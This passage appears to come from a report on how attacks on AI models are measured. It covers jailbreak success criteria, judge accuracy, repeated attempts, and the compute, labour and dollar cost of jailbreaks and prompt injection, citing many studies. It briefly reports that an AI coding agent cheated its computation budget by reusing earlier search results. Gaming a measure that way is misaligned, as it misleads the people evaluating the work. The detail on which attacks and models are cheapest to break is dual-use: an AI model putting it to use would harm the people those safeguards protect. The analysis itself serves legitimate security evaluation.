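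Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, search for odd strings. GCG uses gradients, while PRS combines a random search with a fixed template. At first the limit stopped nearly all of their attempts. The researchers then adapted both methods to search only among strings within the limit. PRS still succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the limit, and GCG fell from 28% to 24%. Both did better than the three methods designed to write fluent text, so an attack that looks impractical because it produces gibberish may only need adapting.

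A stricter limit has more effect. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that 95% of ordinary text would pass, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the model Llama2-7b in a test with 50 requests. However, a company using this limit as a filter would reject about one ordinary text in twenty.

The limit also works unevenly across languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the original version of the filter rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 52% in Polish and 38% in French, but 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. They consider the results good overall for a filter built on a mainly English collection, but a Finnish speaker could hardly use a system with this filter.

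A more basic weakness is that the perplexity limit only requires a prompt to look ordinary, whereas the norm ball is meant to keep the right answer the same. A role-play written in plain English passes easily, and so does a request to repeat a harmful text. The limit makes it fairer to compare methods that produce gibberish with methods that produce prose, but it does not settle which prompts should count as attacks.

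### What counts as success

An attack on an image classifier usually succeeds if the classifier assigns a wrong label. Researchers know the correct label in advance, so a program can count the errors. They only have to specify whether any wrong label counts or the attacker must produce a particular one, which is harder.

Researchers attacking a vehicle can test only whether a false object appears in the sensor data, or also whether the vehicle brakes. Braking is closer to the harm people worry about, but it depends on more than the perception model. Data from other sensors may conflict with the false object, or the planner may ignore an object that appears only briefly. The vehicle might also have braked anyway, so the test needs comparison runs without the attack.

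Command injection often has the clearest test of success because the attacker wants a specific action. Researchers can check whether the agent sent the email, changed the file or, as in Zscaler's test, made the payment. Rando and colleagues note that these direct checks need a realistic environment with working tools. Such environments take a lot of work to build, and many studies simulate them and use a language model to judge the result.

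Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found three definitions in use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a real attempt to answer, or its answer achieves the harmful purpose of the request. These differences are one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates.

Their own benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. The score from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, looks only at the quality of the help:

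$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here $\text{refused}$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it would count as a violation for Maple and colleagues, but would get a low score from Souly and colleagues. Both standards can be reasonable, since a company worried about its reputation may care about the praise and a police force about the instructions.

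### How far judges disagree with people

Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers usually use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. The earliest programs searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counted any answer without one as a success. Souly and colleagues tested this method and several others against 1,361 answers that five people had rated for harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average. Several judges based on language models overestimated it by 0.15 to 0.35. Souly and colleagues' own judge and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark had almost no bias, at about 0.01.

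The large errors arose because the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues found this in two tests, one applying the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training and the other applying them to harmless exam questions. A judge that only looks for a refusal therefore counts a jailbreak as successful even when the model can no longer answer well.

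Phrase matching still produces extreme results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small models. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, compared with 62.7% for a trained classifier and 2.7% for a language model following Souly and colleagues' instructions. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for the classifier only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than the language model on an attack based on nested fictional scenes, where it counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%.

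Newer judges also give different results. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two recently released judges, and the attack success rates they produced for the same two models differed by about 30%.

In two studies, the better judges usually agreed with people. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that six judges matched the human labels 77% to 92% of the time. The HarmBench classifier matched them most often, though it missed 18% of the successes that people had identified. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human labels. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JADES's developers had built the first set, which may have helped it there, but it came first on both.

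When successes are rare, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In Mu's second set, people had marked only 73 of 330 answers as successful, so a judge that labeled every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but more than a third of the answers it labeled successful were failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which did very well for Boreiko and colleagues, was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

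The choice of answers probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues gave people only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on just 1,437 of them (22%). This selection removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and left many answers that one judge had wrongly marked as harmful. For the accuracy figures, they balanced harmful and harmless answers. The study is good evidence that judges do badly on difficult cases and make similar mistakes, but it does not show that they do no better than chance on ordinary ones. It also cannot show how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

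Human labels are not perfect either. When nine people labelled the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation, where 1 would be complete agreement, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two underlying scales. People also use different standards. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

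A judge's errors would matter less if they affected every model equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they don't. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time on two models. On one, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. On the other, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. A reader would conclude that the second model is safer, when only the judge's errors differ.

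### How the number of attempts changes a score

"Attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, and Maple and colleagues do calculate it from individual answers. But many jailbreak studies, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, count the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. This makes the number of attempts very important. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

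$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392, with no change to the attack or the model.

The last figure comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG. But they had drawn 392 answers per request for their own method and one for GCG, so the two percentages measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two other attacks, rewording and nested fiction, by changing the number of answers allowed and the way one attack searched. Rewording's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while nested fiction's rose from 32% to 66%.

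The formula can mislead when $p$ is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts should succeed on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed on only 1% of requests. Applying the formula to an average tends to overstate the gain from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that making a model's answers more random could make repeated attempts much more effective while barely changing the average, because more requests then had a small chance of success.

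Attempts are not independent when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because repeating the prompt a hundred times is then no more likely to succeed than trying it once. They are also not independent when the attacker uses each answer to improve the next prompt, which raises the chance that later attempts succeed. A defender can lower that chance by blocking a user after several suspicious requests. In a video, neighbouring frames look so similar that a sticker that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so 30 frames amount to far fewer than 30 independent trials.

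Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. This correction is rough and may be too severe, because a request with several flagged answers has several chances of containing a real success. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting more than one flagged answer per request instead of stopping at the first.

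The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who computes a perturbation on their own copy of a model can restart the search thousands of times without anyone noticing. A jailbreaker who sends thousands of harmful requests to a commercial service risks losing the account, and someone with a laser at the roadside has only the few seconds it takes the vehicle to pass.

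## The cost in computation and queries

A query is one request to the target model, and an attack's query cost is the number of requests it needs. Researchers often measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. An attack can need a lot of one and little of the other. Someone who computes an image on a surrogate model and uploads it once has used trillions of operations but only one query. Attackers who type role-plays into a chatbot may make fifty queries and do no computation of their own.

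In cryptography, the work factor of a system is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible keys, so an attacker who can only try them one by one needs about $2^{127}$ attempts on average, which is infeasible. But a work factor holds only until someone finds a faster attack. Attackers of AI models already have many methods better than guessing, so the computation or number of queries measured for any attack is an upper limit on what a clever attacker would need.

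### Following a gradient in pixels and in text

Each step of projected gradient descent takes one forward pass through the model to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The gradient covers every pixel value at once, and because pixels can change by tiny amounts, it predicts the effect of a small step fairly reliably. A forward pass through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes roughly 8 billion FLOPs, so a 40-step attack on it takes about 1 trillion (1 TFLOP).

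An attacker can't make tiny changes to text and has to replace one token with another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The gradient only estimates the effect of such a large change, so GCG, the gradient attack on text mentioned earlier, uses it to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on candidates from the list. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used a version that adds 20 tokens to a request and shortlists 256 replacements for each position. At every step it tests 128 of these 5,120 swaps and keeps the best. Changing one token this way takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, compared with about three for the image attack to adjust every pixel.

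An attacker without access to gradients has to estimate them. Testing each value in a 224-by-224-pixel color image separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step, so practical methods try random directions or change whole patches. These methods need more queries when the model returns only labels.

Text attacks that don't use gradients can require much less computation and far fewer queries. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model uses the target's refusal to rewrite the request. That model can already phrase a request in many ways, so each attempt can be a sensible guess. The figures below are rough because they depend on the target and on how long the attacker keeps trying.

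| Attack | What the attacker sees | Typical effort for one picture or request |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on a picture | Weights and gradients | 7 to 100 steps, sometimes with restarts |
| Search on a picture | Scores | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries |
| Search on a picture | Labels only | Thousands of queries, sometimes far more |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 500 steps, with hundreds of swaps tested at each |
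| PAIR | Answers | About 20 queries |
| Best-of-N | Answers | Up to 10,000 queries |

Command injection can take one attempt or hundreds. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's order. One ready-made command worked in 10.4% of the scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Their attacker, a language model that writes new commands and revises the ones that fail, succeeded in more than 70% when allowed up to several hundred attempts per scenario. It was told after each attempt whether the command had worked, and was also given the user's task and the agent's visible actions. Someone who plants a command on a web page usually gets no such feedback.

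Neither computation nor the number of queries measures the cost of sensor spoofing well. Petit and colleagues produced their false walls without computing anything on a model, and their main cost was equipment.

### Measuring risk against computation

A test that allows ten attempts counts a model as failing whether it complies with a harmful request on the first attempt or the tenth. To distinguish these cases, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded how much computation each attack had used by the time it succeeded.

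They tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways of presenting a request, such as a role-play or an encoding. The requests came from two benchmarks, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. Let $c_t$ be the cost of step $t$, and $s_t$ the share of requests that have not succeeded before it. The average computation per request after $k$ steps is then

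$$\bar{C}_k = s_1 c_1 + s_2 c_2 + \dots + s_k c_k$$

A request stops adding to the total computation once it succeeds, and a request that never succeeds uses every step. Plotting the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation, $\bar{C}_k$, gives a "risk-compute curve". The main summary figure is the average computation at which the curve first reaches 50%.

These are the HarmBench results for the nine models that the researchers attacked directly. They used the tenth only to test transfer.

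| Model | TFLOPs to 50%: GCG | PAIR | Templates | Success within ten steps: GCG / PAIR / templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Tulu3-8B, SFT | not reached | not reached | 52 | 31% / 42% / 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 52% / 75% / 67% |
| Tulu3-8B, RLVR | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% / 79% / 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% / 99% / 99% |
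| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% / 97% / 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% / 97% / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 | 36% / 98% / 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 | 67% / 75% / 83% |

Templates needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate on every model. An attacker free to choose would use them, so the closest figure to a work factor for Tulu3-8B-DPO is 41 TFLOPs. The 521 TFLOPs for GCG matters only if the attacker insists on using gradients. The method that reaches 50% with the least computation doesn't always have the highest eventual success rate. On the same model, PAIR eventually succeeded on 75% of requests and templates on 67%.

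The four Tulu3 models come from successive stages of training one model. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. SFT made the model harder to attack, but DPO undid part of that gain. RLVR made little difference to the computation needed for GCG and PAIR, but reduced that needed for the template attack from 41 to 26 TFLOPs.

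Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have made the models less likely to refuse. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. The results also come from a single series of models, so they show that later training can weaken safeguards but not how often it does.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Attacking it with PAIR and templates took more computation than attacking the ordinary model, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers point out that the safety training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Protection also varied by subject. With templates, harassment and bullying requests took the most computation, about five times as much as cybercrime requests, which took the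 least.

Larger models take more compute to attack. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold with GCG and 2.8-fold with templates. Most of the GCG increase comes from running the larger model, which takes about 15 times as much compute per step because the model is about 15 times as large. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more resistant to GCG, and it is, but by less than the 20-fold figure suggests. The fall in GCG's success rate, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence of resistance.

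Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which people commonly run for hundreds. "Not reached" in the table means that an attack ran out of steps, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with more.

### One step, worked out

The formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues give for one step of GCG is

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, because each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The 128 counts the candidate swaps, and the 3 accounts for the gradient. $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request with its added tokens, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the answer. The last term is the computation for the judge, a model with $N_J$ parameters that reads $L_J$ tokens.

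The reported average lengths are 80 to 120 tokens for the request, 180 to 320 for the answer and 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input. With the middle of each range, an 8-billion-parameter target and an 8-billion-parameter judge, one step costs:

- for the swaps and the gradient, $131 \times 2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 100 \approx 210$ TFLOPs;
- for the answer, $2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 250 = 4$ TFLOPs;
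- for the judge, $2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 2{,}000 = 32$ TFLOPs.

That makes about 214 TFLOPs without the judge and 246 with it. Over the full range of lengths, the step takes 171 to 257 TFLOPs without the judge and 199 to 292 with it.

A template step only has to generate an answer and judge it, which takes 4 TFLOPs without the judge and 36 with it. A GCG step takes about 53 times as much computation as a template step if the judge is left out, but only about 7 times as much if it is included. Someone who wants a single answer can read it and doesn't need a judge, but someone who automates thousands of requests probably needs one.

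The reported totals do not agree with this formula. GCG reached a 50% success rate on the Tulu3 base model after an average of 59 TFLOPs, about a third of the minimum compute for one step. The totals would still disagree if the first attempt used the starting tokens unchanged and needed no search. On Tulu3-8B-DPO, the success rate after all ten steps was 52%, which suggests that it crossed 50% only at the tenth step. If so, the average should be more than 700 TFLOPs, not the reported 521.

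The template result for the smallest model is wrong in a different way. Ten answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model take about 3 TFLOPs at most, and a single reading by the judge takes at least 29. The reported total of 8.2 TFLOPs is too high for the answers alone and too low if the judge is included.

Shorter texts would explain much of this. The researchers cut the request and answer to 2,500 characters, or roughly 600 tokens of English, before passing them to the judge, so an input of 2,000 tokens is hard to account for. At 500 tokens, the judge would use 8 TFLOPs, almost exactly the amount needed to explain the template result. A GCG step would take about 59 TFLOPs if the request and added tokens totaled about 25. The published description doesn't make clear which lengths the researchers used in the calculation.

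The totals are therefore more useful for ranking attacks than for measuring the absolute amount of computation. The formula puts GCG's computation even higher than the totals do, so GCG still seems to need the most of the three attacks. It also took the longest to run, needing 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, compared with 0.5 to 1 hour for each of the other two. The two benchmarks gave nearly the same rankings, but this does not confirm that the computation was counted correctly, because both used the same counting method and they share some requests.

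### What a FLOP count leaves out

A FLOP count covers running an attack but not inventing it. People wrote the role-plays in JailBroken by hand, and someone who copies one from a forum does none of that work. The target still has to compute one answer to the copied jailbreak, but on a commercial service the provider's computers do this. The attacker uses no FLOPs, and only pays for the query and perhaps puts the account at some risk.

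An attack also takes less computation per user when many people share its result. Suppose a search takes $10^{17}$ FLOPs, or 100,000 TFLOPs, and finds a string that works for many requests. That is far more than any total in the table if only one person uses the string, but if 10,000 people use it, the search takes 10 TFLOPs per user, a quarter of the computation for the template attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO. A defender who relies on making attacks computationally demanding therefore has to consider how often an attacker must repeat the search, as well as how much computation each search takes.

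*Fair ASR* (2026) objects that FLOPs combine resources with different practical limits and that outsiders generally can't calculate them for closed models. Instead, it compares jailbreaks by the number of calls to the target. This measure suits an attacker constrained mainly by a rate limit or the risk of a ban, but it counts a call the same whether it follows hours of preparation or none.

Damianakis and Psounis gave each attack the same amount of computation in their main comparison because the computation needed per attempt varies so much. Including training, one attempt by their attacker took 0.6 seconds of GPU time, against 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival methods. An equal number of attempts would have given those methods several times as much computation.

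The ranking of attacks can change with the set-up, even when studies measure computation in the same unit. Boreiko and colleagues also counted FLOPs, and in their tests PRS, the random search with a fixed template, did best on both success and computation. Without the perplexity limit, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average and PAIR on 13%, the reverse of the order in most of Ehghaghi and colleagues' results. Boreiko and colleagues used different models, added a system prompt that told the target to be safe, and let each attack run until it met its own stopping rule. The longer runs probably helped GCG. PRS also had a handwritten template, and the computation count again left out the work of devising it.

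### Attack methods found by AI agents

AI agents can now help invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave a coding agent, Claude Code, 33 published methods for finding adversarial strings, along with their results. The agent repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed FLOP budget and used the outcome to plan the next one.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content. At $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs per attack, the best agent-written method got 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the screen. The best published method reached 47.5% with the same computation. A second search used small models and random target text, but a method it produced succeeded in all 50 command-injection tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such commands. Published methods with automatically tuned settings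 reached 82%.

Those budgets are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the 521 TFLOPs that GCG needed on Tulu3-8B-DPO. Each attack still took a lot of computation, but the agents got more from the same amount. Finding the method could take little computation by comparison. Each trial run against the screening model had a budget of $10^{15}$ FLOPs, so 300 of them would use as much computation as one attack at the final budget. This excludes the agent's own computation, which the budget did not cover.

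Most of the new methods recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. In one test on random text, the agent's final error (lower is better) was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Discovery therefore took little computation because it built on years of human research, which the FLOP count leaves out, as with the role-play copied from a forum. Late in one run, the agent also cheated the count by starting new searches from the best string of an earlier run, so that the computation already spent on that string was left out. This lowered the error on the training example but did not help on new requests.

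Later work extends automated discovery to attackers who see only a model's outputs. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent rewrote a program that generates jailbreaks, at a total cost of about $116. One resulting set of 200 prompts succeeded 40% of the time on five models that the search had not used, compared with 23% for the best existing set. Success ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2, a stronger model.

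Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, had agents look for reasons why attacks on coding agents succeed, then apply what they found to new cases with one attempt each. The search took 28 to 100 test attacks per setting, not counting any of the reasoning by the agents that planned them. Success averaged 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, but the planning agents ran on different models from those that generated the competing methods' attacks. On one of the three benchmarks, the attacks already published with it did slightly better on average than the new ones and required no search.

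In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used far more computation to train a model to inject commands, about as much as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. The attacker model found more working attacks than human testers had in an earlier competition. In a separate test, another attacker model given the same number of queries succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each answer than when it made independent attempts.

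OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in a later test GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against it. Few outsiders could afford to train such an attacker, so the new model has become much more expensive to attack this way. But GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks in particular, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often.

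## The cost in labour, equipment and money

Computation is often a minor part of what an attack requires. The attacker also has to find wording that works, buy a laser and take it to the roadside, or replace an account the provider has closed.

### Cost per success

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of developing an attack and $c$ the cost of using it once. Each use has a chance $p$ of succeeding and a chance $q$ of getting the attacker caught, which costs the attacker $L$. On average, $n$ uses cost $F + n(c + qL)$ and produce $np$ successes, so

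$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F/n + c + qL}{p}$$

The figures in this example are invented. A jailbreak and a roadside laser attack each cost $6,000 to develop, work 80% of the time and carry a 1% risk of getting caught. Using the jailbreak costs 50 cents, and getting caught costs $20 for a new account. Using the laser costs $200 in travel and time, and getting caught costs $50,000 in fines and legal fees.

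| Number of uses | Jailbreak, cost per success | Roadside laser, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,501 | $8,375 |
| 100 | $76 | $950 |
| 10,000 | $1.63 | $876 |

The two attacks cost about the same if the attacker uses each once. After 10,000 uses, the development cost hardly matters for either. But the laser attack always costs at least $875 per success, because the attacker makes the trip and risks arrest every time.

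A vendor may fix the weakness long before the ten-thousandth use. If each use has a chance $r$ of leading to a patch that ends the attack, the attack lasts $1/r$ uses on average, so $rF$ replaces $F/n$ in the formula. If $r$ is 1%, the jailbreak costs about $76 per success, however often the attacker planned to use it.

The cost model has gaps. Attacks that cost the same aren't necessarily equally dangerous, because one might produce a forbidden answer while another makes a vehicle brake for no reason. An attacker who needs only one answer gains nothing from spreading the fixed cost over many attacks, and some attackers don't care about getting caught.

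### Expert hours to find a jailbreak

Much of the best evidence on labour comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks companies' models to test their safeguards. It measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known jailbreak to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, which took 10 minutes. The second model required a new jailbreak, and the expert needed more than seven hours. The 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing the public jailbreak, so part of the 40-fold difference comes from comparing a copied attack with a new one.

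| Target | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two types of request | Biological misuse; other harms | About 5 hours; 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

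The third row comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute. Companies have put most effort into blocking help with biological weapons, and some of their filters cover only that subject. Davies also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any separate filter and cheaply undo the model's refusal training.

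The Decoder reported that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

These times show that a skilled person could still break some of the best-defended models of early and mid-2026 within a working day. A novice would probably need far longer. The hours exclude the years the experts spent learning skills that they reuse on every model they test. The times don't form a trend, because they mix subjects and models from different companies.

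Automation may replace some of this labour. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

Newer safeguards may also have made jailbreaks harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required the jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. The testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users cannot. However, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with writing exploits, and then added protections against them. Its staff had a bigger advantage than the testers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

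### Prizes and bounties

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

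The second test was a public demonstration of an improved version in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

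The prize money comes to about $15 for each hour that all the participants spent, which is too little to explain why skilled people took part. Many presumably did it for interest or reputation. A prize therefore shows what a company will pay for a jailbreak, which may be far from what an attacker would have to pay people to do the work. The total of 3,700 hours doesn't measure the labour needed for one jailbreak, because it includes the time spent by everyone who failed and by all four winners.

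Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. But a criminal may need an answer to only one question, not all eight.

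In August 2025 OpenAI started a $500,000 red-teaming challenge, a contest to find weaknesses in its open-weight GPT-OSS models (Dataconomy, 2025). The sum was the budget for the whole contest, so it isn't the price of one jailbreak.

Defenders also need a lot of labour and computation, because they have to look for every serious weakness while an attacker needs only one. SC Media reported that GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025, yet at least three groups soon said they had jailbroken it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which would cost over $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour.

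### The price of an automated search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They used a toolkit from their organisation, FAR.AI, with 67 building blocks such as personas, encodings and follow-up prompts, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The requests covered five threat areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

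The attacker in their cost estimate first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Combinations that pass go on to a total of 103 requests, enough to confirm with reasonable confidence that they are reliable. The expected cost is

$$\bar{c}\,\big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar{s}$ the average chance that a combination passes the first test, $V$ the number of combinations and $W$ the number expected to pass both tests. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

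If 5% of combinations pass the first test, the attacker makes about 13 attempts per combination instead of 103. For Grok 4.5, the quick first test cut the estimated cost from $719–$954 to $102–$206, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one by random search |
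|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so skill can replace most of the spending on queries. However, the cost estimates exclude wages and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For an attacker without it, $58 is only a small part of the fixed cost.

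The figure of $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of continuing the same random search. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would work. The figure is weak evidence about the cost of other methods. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one in six hours, which comes to $1,200 at an assumed wage of $200 an hour. The two teams may have faced different defences, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test, but Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's answers. The limit is the same for all four models in biology, which would be unlikely if it reflected each model's own prices, so it is best read as a rough common floor.

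An attacker who can choose between models will pick the one that takes the least labour, equipment and money to attack, provided it is capable enough. Strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5.

### Placing an injected command

Placing a command where an agent might read it usually costs very little. Reviews and comments are normally free to post, and someone with a website can add a sentence at no extra cost. Targeting a particular person takes more work, because the attacker has to learn what that person's agent reads and get text into it, perhaps with an email that passes the spam filter.

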